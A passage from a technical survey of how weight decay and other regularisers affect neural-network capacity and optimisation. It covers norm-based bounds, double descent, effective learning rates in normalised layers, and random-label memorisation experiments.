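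In 1996, Bartlett, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, replaced this count with one that takes the size of the outputs into account. The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is the largest number of inputs that the functions can label in every possible way while clearing a threshold for each input by at least γ. Small weights make that harder. For two-layer networks of sigmoid units, whose outputs level off at both ends, Bartlett proved that it grows no faster than

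A²n/γ²

apart from logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of inputs to the network, and A is a cap on the sum of the absolute output weights. Doubling A quadruples the bound, while adding hidden units leaves it unchanged. The probability of error on new data is then at most the share of training examples that the network gets wrong or classifies by less than γ, plus a term that grows with this dimension and shrinks with more data. Bartlett proved similar bounds for deeper sigmoid networks and took them as support for weight decay.

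Weight decay, however, penalises squared weights, and modern networks mostly use ReLU or similar units. In *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015) bounded the Rademacher complexity of ReLU networks with a cap μ on the ordinary weight norm. Rademacher complexity measures how closely the functions in a class can follow random labels on a given sample. The bound does not depend on width and holds even for infinitely wide layers. It grows as μ raised to the power of the depth d, so doubling μ multiplies it by 4 in a two-layer network and by 32 in a five-layer one. Neyshabur and colleagues proved that some exponential dependence on depth is unavoidable.

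They also proved that some norm constraints do not limit capacity, such as a separate cap on the norm of each unit's incoming weights in networks with at least three layers. If the cap is 1, a single hidden unit can feed the output unit with a weight of at most 1. A hundred identical copies of that unit can each have an output weight of 0.1, because the squares of those weights add up to 1, and together the copies deliver ten times the signal. A wider network can therefore produce larger outputs, so adding parameters still adds capacity. A cap on the total norm prevents this, because each copy adds its own incoming weights to the total.

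These theorems give upper bounds on how far test performance can fall short of training performance. A small norm therefore guarantees a small gap given enough data, but a large norm does not imply a large gap. The bounds also do not predict how many features a network keeps or the rank of its matrices. The weight norm is a poor guide in networks with normalisation layers, because rescaling the weights may not change the function the network computes.

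### Double descent under other measures

In double descent, test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model gains parameters. It peaks near the point where the model can just fit its training data. The second fall seems odd if each parameter adds capacity.

Hastie runs a small simulation with 100 training examples and models of 10 to 271 parameters. Beyond 100 parameters, many solutions fit the data exactly, and Hastie uses the one with the smallest norm. Test error peaked near 100 parameters and then fell. At the peak, the model needed large weights to pass through every training point. With more parameters, it could do so with smaller weights and a smoother curve. Ridge regression with a well-chosen λ had no peak, and its test error stayed fairly flat.

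Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argued that the parameter count in such plots combines two quantities. They repeated earlier experiments with decision trees, boosting (which adds small trees in sequence, each correcting the remaining errors) and linear regression on random features. In the tree experiment, the count first rises because one tree gets more leaves. Once that tree has as many as it can use, the count rises because the experimenter averages more trees. Either change alone gives an ordinary curve, and the peak moves if the switch from adding leaves to adding trees happens earlier.

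In linear regression, the role of added features changes in a less obvious way once they outnumber the n training examples. Curth and colleagues proved that the smallest-norm solution is then the same as ordinary regression on n directions built from all the features. The model never fits more than n numbers to the outputs, and additional features only improve the directions.

They then replaced the parameter count with an effective one. In all three methods, a prediction is a weighted sum of the training outputs. Let s(x) be the vector of weights for input x. Over a set of m inputs, the effective number of parameters is

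(n/m) Σₓ ‖s(x)‖²

For ridge regression on its training inputs, this is the sum of the squared fractions. Under this definition, the four-parameter example at λ = 1 has 2.07 effective parameters rather than 2.49, so even closely related definitions give different numbers.

On unseen inputs, this effective number stopped rising at the switch in all three experiments and fell as Curth and colleagues added more trees or features. When they plotted test error against it, the curve was U-shaped, without a second descent. They did not study deep networks and left open whether the explanation applies to them. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) also redefines degrees of freedom for unseen inputs. It proves that, for ridge regression, the part of the redefined degrees of freedom not due to bias falls steadily to zero as λ grows.

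*Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) plots error against the weight norm instead. It derives formulas for linear regression and for random-feature models, in which a hidden layer keeps its random weights and training adjusts only the output weights. In the random-feature models, double descent disappears. As the norm grows, error follows a U-shaped curve when there are fewer features than examples, and rises in a nearly straight line when there are more. Adding features in that second range lowers both the error and the norm.

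Wang and colleagues conclude that a model with more parameters than examples has a lower error than a smaller model of the same norm. This fits their random-feature experiments, where the number of examples stays fixed, but it does not hold in every setting they analyse. In one linear case with 500 equally strong inputs, their formula gives a squared norm of 12 for both 400 and 750 training examples. The excess error is 6 with 400 examples, when parameters outnumber examples, and 2 with 750. The norm alone therefore cannot determine the error, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that it is the best measure of capacity.

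In these regression models, adding features beyond the number of examples lowers the norm and the effective number of parameters, even at λ = 0. So in a width sweep, a wider model may also do better because its implicit regularisation is stronger, even though the smaller model already had enough parameters.

### Weight norm and the shortest program

Norm and rank describe weights, while the addition network in the first section seemed to have found a compact algorithm. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) proved a link between weight norm and program length for one type of network. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function f is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, in a fixed programming language. Musat's network applies the same transformer block repeatedly and adds a position to its working memory at each step, so it can run any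 program. Its weights have constant precision, meaning that each is a whole multiple of a small number δ, up to a fixed maximum.

Write N for the squared weight norm divided by δ². Among all such networks that compute f, at any width, the smallest N satisfies

N ~ K(f) / log₂K(f)

The sign ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. The proof converts networks into programs and vice versa.

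Converting a network into a program gives a lower limit on the norm N. Every nonzero weight adds at least 1 to N, so a network has at most N nonzero weights. Units with no nonzero incoming weights do nothing, and deleting them leaves at most roughly N units. A program can then list the nonzero weights, using about log₂N bits for the position of each and a number of bits proportional to N for all the values and the layout. With fixed code that simulates the network, the program is about N log₂N bits long. It cannot be shorter than K(f), so N must be at least about K(f)/log₂K(f).

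The conversion from program to network gives a matching upper limit. Musat stores the program's bits in the positions of the nonzero entries of a large, mostly empty matrix. The number of ways to place k entries in a b × b matrix grows so fast that about n/log₂n entries can encode n bits. A small circuit reads the matrix one position at a time, and another part of the network runs the program. Both parts need comparatively few weights when the program is long.

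The result means that a network of this type with a small norm can compute only functions that have short programs, however many parameters it has. Musat also derives a bound on test error that depends on the norm and the number of training examples but not on the network's size.

However, this result is only asymptotic, which is a serious restriction. For a program of 2²⁰ bits (about a million), K/log₂K is roughly 52,000, but Musat's construction as written would use about 387,000 nonzero entries for the stored program alone, more than seven times as many. The ratio of the two counts approaches 1 only for far longer programs.

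The result also depends heavily on constant precision. Each weight in this network is either zero or at least δ in size, so a small norm forces most weights to be exactly zero. Ordinary training uses floating-point weights, which can be much closer to zero, so a network can reduce its squared norm by spreading a computation over many tiny weights without becoming simpler to describe.

Musat's result on training concerns the global optimum, the solution that minimises the data loss plus λ times the norm. If λ is matched to the task, this solution compresses the training data almost as well as any program could. To match the task, λ must grow with the logarithm of the total description length, so a task with a description of 2⁴⁰ bits needs twice the λ of one with 2²⁰. The theorem does not cover how gradient descent would find this solution. The link between the norm and compression also does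 not extend to random weights. Musat proved that, when very wide networks of this type have independent random weights, either almost none have a small norm or almost none ever produce an output.

### Optima, bounds and finite training runs

An older calculation shows that training can reach a solution other than the best one. *Weight decay induced phase transitions in multilayer neural networks*, by Ahr, Biehl and Schlösser, uses statistical physics to describe the states in which very noisy training settles when a student network learns from a teacher network of the same design. Without weight decay, the student's weights grew without limit. With a decay of 0.001, a student with one unit had two stable states, one with large weights and a high error and one with small weights and a low error. The small-weight state became the better one at about 15 on a scaled count of training examples,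 but the large-weight state remained stable up to about 21.6. In simulations, the starting weights determined which state the student ended in.

Hidden units raise a similar problem. In very large networks with a decay of 0.0001, the best state above a scaled count of about 88 had each student unit matching a particular teacher unit, but a state in which all the student units did the same job also remained stable. A network in the second state would use far fewer distinct features than its width allows, and neither a shortage of parameters nor the optimum of the penalised loss would explain why.

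A short training run could also end before the L2 penalty behaves like a nuclear norm, because the imbalance between two multiplied matrices takes time to shrink. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate α, it halves after ln 2/(2αλ) steps, which is about 11,600 steps at α = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1. Kobayashi and colleagues extend their result to momentum and decoupled decay, but Adam's separate step sizes break the exact cancellation behind the formula.

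The theory therefore predicts that a penalty favours fewer singular directions, merged units or, in Musat's networks, shorter programs. It does not guarantee in general that a finite training run with a practical optimiser will reach such a solution, or that the solution it finds will be close to the optimum.

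## Experiments on how weight decay changes optimisation

The theory so far describes how a penalty on the weights constrains the learned function. In networks with normalisation layers, weight decay also changes the effective learning rate, and varying the regularisation strength alone cannot separate this effect on optimisation from the effect on capacity.

### Scale invariance and the effective learning rate

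Batch normalisation, a normalisation layer common in image classifiers, standardises each unit's input by subtracting its mean over a batch of training examples and dividing by the standard deviation. If all the weights feeding into the unit grow by a factor c, the mean and the standard deviation grow by c too, and the factor cancels. The loss is then scale-invariant in those weights, and differentiating the first line below gives the second:

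f(cθ) = f(θ)

∇f(cθ) = ∇f(θ)/c

Doubling the weights leaves the function unchanged but halves the gradient. A step of plain gradient descent is then half as long while the weight vector is twice as long, so its direction turns a quarter as far. Since the function depends only on the direction of the weight vector, the effective learning rate is α/‖θ‖².

Van Laarhoven (2017) pointed out in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* that an L2 penalty on normalised weights rules out no function, because the weights can shrink towards zero without raising the loss. The penalty does reduce ‖θ‖, which raises the effective learning rate. For Adam, which divides out most of the gradient's size, the effective rate is α/‖θ‖.

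The exact argument applies only to networks with a normalisation layer. *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* (2025) studies how well separately trained networks can be combined into one. In networks with normalisation, more weight decay had much the same effect as a higher learning rate, but a network without normalisation showed no such trend.

### The balance between gradients and decay

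Scale invariance also puts the gradient at right angles to the weights, since moving along the weights does not change the loss. By Pythagoras' theorem, every gradient step lengthens the weights, and decay shortens them again. With g for the gradient and decay of αλ per step,

‖θ_new‖² = (1 − αλ)²‖θ‖² + α²‖g‖²

The two effects balance when ‖g‖/‖θ‖ ≈ √(2λ/α), and each step then moves the weights by a fraction √(2αλ) of their length. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, checked this on ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier, with α = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001. The layers started with different ratios of gradient to weight, but all soon converged to the predicted value, about 0.045. Each step therefore moved the weights by about 0.45% of their length. Doubling λ would raise that figure by 41%, exactly as doubling α would. (Van Laarhoven's paper prints the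 settled effective rate as √(α/λ), but its own formulas give √(αλ).)

*Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2023) derives a similar balance for AdamW by treating training as a random walk. At α = 0.0006 and λ = 0.1, with the usual averaging constant β₁ = 0.9, its formula gives a turn of about 0.14 degrees per step. The influence of the initial norm fades by a factor of e in about 8,300 steps. When Adam uses an L2 penalty instead, the turn per step at equilibrium also depends on gradient size, so changing λ can alter how fast some layers learn relative to others.

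Most training schedules lower the learning rate α towards the end, which under AdamW also lowers the norm at which the weights settle. In a language model with 120 million parameters, Defazio saw the norm fall rapidly under AdamW but stay far steadier when the decay coefficient shrank along with α. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, found the same contrast at about 932 million parameters. A late fall in the weight norm may therefore come from the schedule rather than from the network finding a simpler solution.

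The balance can be unstable even at a constant learning rate. In *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, Amin, Chang and Khanna (2026) solved a small normalised regression model exactly and proved that nearby states move away from its balance point. When the gradient becomes small, decay shrinks the weights and raises the effective rate until the steps overshoot, which makes the weights grow again. Defazio's smoothed measurements suggest that the balance still describes average behaviour well in a large, noisy training run.

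Without decay, scale-invariant weights only grow, and the effective learning rate keeps falling. Choosing a higher learning rate does not make up for this. Kosson and colleagues explain in their study of learning-rate transfer that the weight norm eventually becomes proportional to the peak learning rate, so the size of a step relative to the weights no longer depends on that rate. Raising the learning rate continually does compensate. For plain gradient descent on scale-invariant weights, decay at a constant α gives exactly the same sequence of functions as no decay with a learning rate that grows by a factor of 1/(1 − αλ)² at every step. At Defazio's settings, this learning rate would double about every 35,000 steps. *Position* (2025) proves a more general equivalence that includes momentum.

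### Three mechanisms in image classifiers

In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested how much of weight decay's benefit comes from the effective learning rate. They trained two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet32, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples), weight decay raised the accuracy of ResNet32 on CIFAR-100 from 73.6% to 77.7%. All layers except the last had batch normalisation, so weight decay could directly restrict the network's function only in the last layer.

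Zhang and colleagues first applied decay to the last layer alone, to all the other layers, or to every layer. Decay on the normalised layers produced most of the gain in accuracy, and decay on the last layer made almost no difference. They then trained a network without decay and, after each epoch, rescaled every normalised layer to the norm it had at that point in the run with decay. This left the network's predictions unchanged but matched its effective learning rates to those of the run with decay. The rescaling closed almost the entire gap in accuracy, and adding decay to the last layer closed the rest. In this network, the benefit of decay therefore came mainly from higher effective learning rates, which Zhang and colleagues connect to the regularising effect of noisier gradients.

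The second mechanism does limit the function. When a network without batch normalisation is trained with K-FAC, an optimiser that divides the gradient by an estimate of the loss's curvature, weight decay approximates a penalty on what Zhang and colleagues call the Gauss–Newton norm. For a ReLU network without bias terms, the exact version of this norm is proportional to the average squared size of the outputs. For a linear network with standardised inputs, the K-FAC version is proportional to the squared size of the input Jacobian, the matrix of output changes per unit change in the input.

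Measurements on nonlinear networks agreed with this account. Weight decay reduced the squared Jacobian norm of VGG16 from 498 to 51 with K-FAC and from 564 to 142 with SGD. Without batch normalisation or data augmentation, weight decay raised VGG16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.9% to 89.8% with K-FAC and from 83.2% to 84.9% with SGD. Zhang and colleagues interpret weight decay under K-FAC as a constraint on capacity, but they reject this interpretation for SGD and Adam in networks with batch normalisation.

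The third mechanism is specific to second-order optimisers such as K-FAC. These divide the gradient by an estimate of the curvature, after adding a constant called damping to keep the division stable. Without weight decay, the weights in scale-invariant layers grow, which shrinks the curvature until the damping dominates and K-FAC behaves like ordinary gradient descent. Weight decay prevents this by keeping the weights small.

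### The case against weight decay as an explicit regulariser

In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) extended the argument to networks that are not exactly scale-invariant. They concluded that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", although they soften this to "seldom" in the closing section.

Their image experiments trained ResNet18 with SGD over a grid of learning rates and decay strengths. The table gives some of the test errors on CIFAR-10, using a running average of the weights:

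| λ | α = 0.001 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 25% | 17% | 13% |
| 0.0025 | 30% | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| 0.0075 | 37% | 11% | 8% | 9% |

At α = 0.05, weight decay halved the error, but at α = 0.001 it made no consistent difference. The product αλ predicted the error fairly well. For example, three pairs of α and λ with αλ = 0.00025 all gave an error of 10%.

The column for α = 0.001 is weak evidence by itself. Even at λ = 0.01, the strongest decay in the CIFAR-10 error table, a weight with no gradient would need about 69,000 steps to halve, so decay may have had too little time to act. A longer experiment by D'Angelo and colleagues addresses this objection. They trained for 500 epochs, with learning rates that differed between runs for the first 250 epochs and the same low rate afterwards. Runs with equal λ ended with the same training loss and weight norm,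 and hence the same penalised loss. The runs that began with a high learning rate still had lower test error, so the value of the penalty cannot explain the difference.

Their explanation relies on noise. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, keeps falling as a network that already classifies its training data correctly makes its outputs larger. Without decay, the weights grow, the loss approaches zero, and the noise in the gradient disappears. Decay with a high learning rate holds the loss up and keeps the noise going. D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that the average of the noisy path then minimises

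f(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + ασ²‖J‖²

where σ is the strength of the noise and J is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the weights. The measured Jacobian norm did fall as αλ rose. In a separate test, they fixed the norm of a scale-invariant ResNet18 at 1 and varied only the learning rate. Test error was still lowest at an intermediate rate, so neither decay nor a changing norm is necessary for this effect.

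However, a smaller Jacobian also restricts which solutions training reaches. If the conjecture is right, weight decay lowers effective capacity indirectly, by strengthening the implicit regularisation of SGD. The conjectured objective still includes the L2 term, and the image experiments include no run without decay at a matched effective rate. The experiments support the claim that the penalty's value does not determine test error, but they do not show that the penalty leaves the function unrestricted.

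D'Angelo and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters for 50,000 steps on web text, with weight decay λ = 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The final training loss was lower with decay, the opposite of what a simple capacity limit would produce. The gap between training and validation loss stayed near zero even without decay, so there was almost no overfitting to prevent. They then trained models without decay on learning-rate schedules that reproduced α/‖θ‖ from each run with decay, and the loss curves matched those of the original runs throughout training.

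The match required 32-bit numbers. The matched runs diverged in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that stores fewer digits. In a second set-up with longer passages and α = 0.001, all three seeds without decay diverged in bfloat16, while training with decay was stable. A failure at λ = 0 may therefore be due to limited numerical precision, which is also a problem in grokking experiments.

D'Angelo and colleagues did not compare the rank of the matched models' matrices or the features they represent. These can differ even when the loss is the same, so the models may have learned different things. The models also trained for about one pass over fresh text, where overfitting is hardly possible. Strong weight decay does reduce overfitting when text is repeated.

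### Weight decay at the edge of stability

Weight decay also affects the curvature of the loss where training settles. Sharpness, S, is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. On a bowl-shaped loss, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − αS, so the steps overshoot by more each time if S exceeds 2/α. In neural networks, sharpness tends to rise to about this level and then hover there, which is called the edge of stability. An L2 penalty adds λ to the curvature in every direction, so one would expect S to hover at 2/α − λ.

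In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction by training a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, computing each gradient from the whole training set. Weight decay slowed the rise in sharpness in both networks. In the convolutional network, it then damped the oscillations around the usual threshold. In the MLP, decay above a critical strength made sharpness settle below that threshold. When α and λ were both 0.02, sharpness settled at about 80 instead of the expected 99.98.

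Their model follows two quantities: x, the displacement along the sharpest direction, and y, the sharpness minus 2/α. In simplified form,

x ← −x(1 + αy + αλ)

y ← (1 − αλ)y + α(p − bx²/2 − λc)

Here p is the tendency of training to increase sharpness, b sets how strongly large swings in x reduce it, and c measures how much sharpness depends on the overall size of the weights. If y is above −λ, x changes sign and grows at every step. The growing swings reduce sharpness until they shrink, and sharpness then rises again. Weight decay damps this cycle. For c = 0, the oscillations in sharpness fade as e^(−λαt/2) after t steps, so they halve about every 6,900 steps at α = 0.01 and λ = 0.02.

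The term λc explains the lower level of sharpness in the MLP. When larger weights make the loss sharper, shrinking them reduces sharpness directly. If c exceeds p/λ + λ, this reduction outweighs the tendency of sharpness to rise, and sharpness settles below 2/α − λ. The measured c crossed this critical value early in MLPs with strong decay but not in the convolutional networks. The model also predicts that the swings vanish at the lower level, but the MLP's loss still rose on many individual steps.

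Saether and colleagues also describe weight decay as "a dynamic limit on representational complexity". Their evidence is that the largest eigenvalue of the MLP's tangent kernel fell as λ increased. This eigenvalue measures how strongly the outputs can respond to a small change in the weights, not how many features the network has or what it could represent, so the result is suggestive at best. A width sweep that tracked features or rank would test the claim more directly. The contrast between architectures is also uncertain, because the MLP had more parameters than the convolutional network (about 657,000 versus 31,000) and a higher learning rate (0.02 versus 0.01).

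### Separating optimisation from capacity

If removing weight decay brings back missing features, the penalty on the weights they need may have outweighed the reduction in loss they provided. Alternatively, removing decay may have changed the learning speed and led training to a different solution. Three controls help distinguish these explanations.

The most direct control is a run at λ = 0 with the same effective learning rate as the run with decay. In scale-invariant layers, the experimenter can copy the norms from the run with decay, as Zhang and colleagues did. In other layers, copying the norms would change the function and reimpose the constraint under test, so a matched learning-rate schedule is safer. If the matched run still drops the same features, the explicit penalty was not needed to remove them. The comparison should use 32-bit numbers and has to measure the outcome in question,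 such as feature count or rank, because a matching loss is not enough.

Applying decay only to chosen layers provides a second check. In a scale-invariant layer, neither a decay step nor a norm clamp changes the function, so any effect must come through later gradient steps. In the remaining layers, decay can also change the function directly. In a transformer, these layers usually include the query and key matrices, where smaller weights make attention more even unless the model normalises queries and keys. Kobayashi and colleagues' low-rank result concerns these matrices, so it does not conflict with the finding that decay on normalised layers acts through the learning rate.

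The third control replaces weight decay with a penalty on the function, such as the average squared size of the outputs. Shrinking weights whose size doesn't affect the function does not reduce this penalty. If features disappear as the penalty grows while the effective learning rate stays matched, limiting the function is enough to remove them. Zhang and colleagues tested this idea only indirectly, through K-FAC, and measured accuracy and Jacobian norms but did not count features.

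## Random-label tests with regularisers on and off

If the labels in a training set are random, learning some of them doesn't help a network predict the others. The network can fit them only by memorising them, so its training accuracy reflects how much it has memorised, while its accuracy on new examples stays at chance. Repeating the test with weight decay or dropout switched on shows whether the regulariser reduces memorisation.

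Accuracy is a coarse measure because it ignores how confident the network is. Song and Ye, adapting a definition from Morris and colleagues, count bits instead. Suppose there are n examples and V possible labels, and the network gives probability p(yᵢ|xᵢ) to the correct label yᵢ of input xᵢ. The total memorisation is

M = Σᵢ [log₂V + log₂p(yᵢ|xᵢ)]

The first term is the number of bits needed to specify a label from scratch. The second, which is zero or negative, subtracts the bits still needed once we know the network's prediction. With ten possible labels, a correct answer given with certainty counts as 3.32 bits and one given with probability 0.6 as 2.58 bits. A uniform guess counts as zero, and a confident mistake lowers the total.

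M can't exceed n log₂V, the number of bits in the labels. A network that reaches this maximum may be able to store more, so measuring its capacity requires enlarging the dataset until M stops growing.

### Image classifiers with default regularisers

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They trained two MLPs with 512 units in each hidden layer and small versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet. The table gives the training accuracy on random labels, without regularisers and with weight decay at each model's default strength.

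| Network | Parameters | No regulariser | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 100% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 99.82% | failed to converge |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 100% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 99.34% | 99.21% |

Only AlexNet shows any sign that regularisation limits what a network can fit. It fitted the random labels without weight decay but failed with it, so a shortage of parameters can't explain the failure. Weight decay may still have disrupted the optimisation rather than ruled out the solution. Inception's result is weak evidence against such a limit, because weight decay hardly restricts the function of layers with batch normalisation. The MLPs give a fairer test because they have plain fully connected layers, and default weight decay made almost no difference to their fit.

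Data augmentation alters the images at random in every epoch, which makes the task harder because the network has to attach the same random label to many versions of one image. Inception still averaged 99.93% training accuracy with random cropping and 99.28% with flips and rotations. For these runs, Zhang and colleagues trained for longer and changed a decay factor from 0.95 to 0.999. They call it the weight decay factor, but 0.95 matches their learning-rate schedule. At 0.95, the learning rate halves about every 14 epochs, so training could have stalled early and looked like a lack of capacity.

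The CIFAR-10 test also requires the networks to memorise little information for their size. The random labels contain about 166,000 bits, or 0.1 bits per parameter for Inception. A regulariser could therefore remove much of a network's capacity and still leave enough to fit these labels.

ImageNet, with 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, is a harder test, since its random labels contain about 12.8 million bits. A larger network, Inception V3, fitted 95.2% of the random labels without regularisers, 87.8% with weight decay, and 91.2% with weight decay and dropout. Weight decay lowered accuracy by about seven points, but adding dropout raised it by about three, which is hard to explain if each regulariser only reduces capacity. Zhang and colleagues did not retune the settings for random labels and thought that tuning could probably bring accuracy to 100%. The differences may therefore reflect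 training speed as much as capacity.

On the true labels, the networks generalised fairly well without any of these regularisers. Inception V3's test accuracy on ImageNet was 77.8% with augmentation, dropout and weight decay, 73.0% with augmentation alone, and 59.8% with none of them. On CIFAR-10, turning weight decay on or off changed the small Inception's test accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. However, they tested each regulariser at one strength, so their results show only that networks can still memorise a great deal under the usual amounts of regularisation.

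### Regularisers that slow the fitting of noise

Arpit and colleagues trained an AlexNet-style network on CIFAR-10 with true labels and with random labels, varying weight decay from 0 to 1, dropout rates from 0 to 0.9, and the strength of several kinds of added noise. For each setting they compared the final training accuracy on random labels with the best validation accuracy on true labels. In this test, an ideal regulariser would lower the training accuracy on random labels without changing the validation accuracy on true labels.

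Dropout came closest to this among the single methods, and it worked better still when combined with adversarial training, which adds slightly altered images chosen to change the network's answer. The ranking of regularisers by how much they slowed training also differed between random and real labels, so they do more than slow all learning by the same factor. One plausible reason is that thousands of images reinforce a shared pattern, but only one reinforces each random label. If dropout removes the units that hold such a label, no other example helps to restore it.

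Arpit and colleagues describe the effect as a limit on how fast the network memorises. This description is safer because low accuracy at the end of training can mean either that the regulariser prevents memorisation or that the network needs more time. In their experiments with two-layer MLPs, networks with fewer hidden units also took more epochs to reach 100% training accuracy, and the delay was greater when noise replaced some of the inputs.

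Prior training can have a similar effect. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that larger transformers need fewer presentations to memorise a random binary sequence, and that a model trained to memorise such sequences then learns new ones in fewer presentations, even though its number of parameters has not changed.

Arpit and colleagues varied dropout at only one network width, so their results do not show whether the limit on memorisation would persist in wider networks.

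### What 3.6 bits per parameter measures

Morris and colleagues' estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter is a capacity in this sense, rather than just a pass-or-fail result. *How much can language models memorize?*, the later conference version of their paper, keeps the figure. The study as a whole covers hundreds of transformers with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters.

The estimate comes from varying model size, dataset size and numerical precision, but not the strength of a regulariser. It is only a lower bound on what the architecture could store, since a better procedure might enable it to store more. Finding out how much weight decay or dropout would reduce storage would require repeating the measurement at several strengths, including zero. Storage grows in proportion to the parameter count, as expected of a parameter-limited result, but that classification is incomplete without a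 regulariser sweep.

Measured capacity also depends on the training procedure. In *memcap-results*, a small replication, pngwn trained GPT-2 models on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence contains 693 bits, 11 for every token after the first. The models stored 3.14 bits per parameter at 0.54 million parameters and 3.50 at 1.86 million, but only 2.64 at 8.44 million. The last figure is a lower bound, because optimisation failed before the model reached its capacity.

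Even a single linear layer shows this dependence. In *Memory 1*, Liu found that such a layer, with 40 possible labels, could memorise about four random labels per input dimension, or roughly half a bit per weight. Whether storage levelled off cleanly beyond that point depended on the learning rate. Liu used the same rate for every layer, which was too low for the smallest and too high for the largest.

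In Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models*, models stored 2 bits of synthetic facts per parameter, even after their weights were rounded to 8-bit numbers, but this required about 1,000 exposures to each fact. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that limited tuning and short training have made earlier estimates of capacity too low. They trained one-layer transformers without dropout on random facts, searched automatically for the best weight decay and other settings, and allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact. For datasets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the smallest width that could memorise all N facts grew as the logarithm of N. Capacity therefore grows exponentially with width, while the number of parameters outside the embedding table (which holds a vector for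 each entity and relation) grows only as the square of the width.

The embedding table must store much of the information, though. The number of bits in N random facts grows at least in proportion to N, and a network with fixed numerical precision can't hold more bits than its weights contain. In these experiments the vocabulary, and with it the embedding table, grew with the dataset. If the vocabulary grows in proportion to N, both the total number of parameters and the number of bits grow roughly as N log N, so the result is compatible with a constant number of bits per parameter. The result does show that researchers who report a capacity need to specify which parameters they counted and how thoroughly they tuned the regulariser.

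### Random-label heads on trained networks

A network trained only on random labels may behave differently from one trained on a real task. *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric* (Becker and Risse, 2024) introduced a way to run both tasks at once, and *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) simplified and extended it. Each training image gets a fixed random label in addition to its true one. An extra output layer, called a head, is trained to predict the random label from the network's last hidden layer. The random-label loss changes only the head's weights, so the rest of the network learns the true task as usual.

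The score is the head's accuracy on random labels. Since the labels never influence the rest of the network, the head has to store them. The score therefore measures how well the network's features separate individual training images, not the number of bits in the network. It also depends on the size of the head, since a head that is too small can fail on a large dataset. But the head can't fit the labels without suitable features. Becker and colleagues found that a head trained on the features of an untrained vision transformer could not fit them. After the transformer had learned to classify ImageNet, the score reached about 70%, with 100,000 possible random labels.

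In both studies, dropout and weight decay lowered the score of a WideResNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-100. So did label smoothing, which shifts part of the target probability from the correct class to the others. Becker and colleagues also randomised 10% of the ImageNet labels and compared the score with a more direct measure, the number of randomised labels that the vision transformer fitted. Strong weight decay pushed both the score and the accuracy on the randomised labels close to zero. Strong enough regularisation can thus stop a large network from memorising, though Zhang and colleagues' default settings mostly did not.

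The score also rose with the width of the WideResNet until it reached 100%. Across widths, it correlated strongly with the accuracy Becker and colleagues got when they trained the whole network on random labels. These runs used no other regulariser, so the number of parameters limits the score in the narrow networks. At a width where an unregularised network scores close to 100%, dropout or weight decay can still lower the score. There is no grid of results showing whether extra width makes up for a given amount of dropout or decay. Since WideResNets use batch normalisation, weight decay may lower their scores mainly by changing the effective learning rate.

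The two studies reach different conclusions about whether lowering the score improves test accuracy. Both add a penalty that trains the features to make the head fail. Becker and Risse found that it reduced memorisation on CIFAR-100 without improving test accuracy. Accuracy did rise in some settings, but for other reasons. At low learning rates, the penalty acted like a higher learning rate, and in networks without label smoothing, it acted much like label smoothing. When label smoothing was already set to its best value, a stronger penalty only lowered test accuracy.

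Using a revised penalty, Becker and colleagues raised the vision transformer's test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points to 68.5%. As a control, they reshuffled the random labels in every epoch, which left the head nothing to memorise, and the gain disappeared. On CIFAR-100, test accuracy fell for both a vision transformer and the WideResNet, so the dataset probably matters more than the architecture.

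Becker and colleagues suggest that memorisation helps when a dataset contains too few examples of each pattern. Several of their experiments support this. The penalty stopped helping on small subsets of ImageNet, and in a version of ImageNet with some rare classes, a network trained with the penalty failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. Part of the harm on CIFAR-100 arose more simply from near-duplicates of training images in the test set, which reward memorisation. The penalty did less damage when those duplicates were replaced.

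Memorisation can also occur elsewhere in the network when one head's score is low. When Becker and colleagues penalised a head on the last of the transformer's 12 layers, the scores of heads on layers 2 to 6 went up. Penalising all 12 layers lowered every score but did not improve test accuracy. Likewise, if the only head is on the last layer, a low score under dropout or weight decay may not rule out memorisation in earlier layers.

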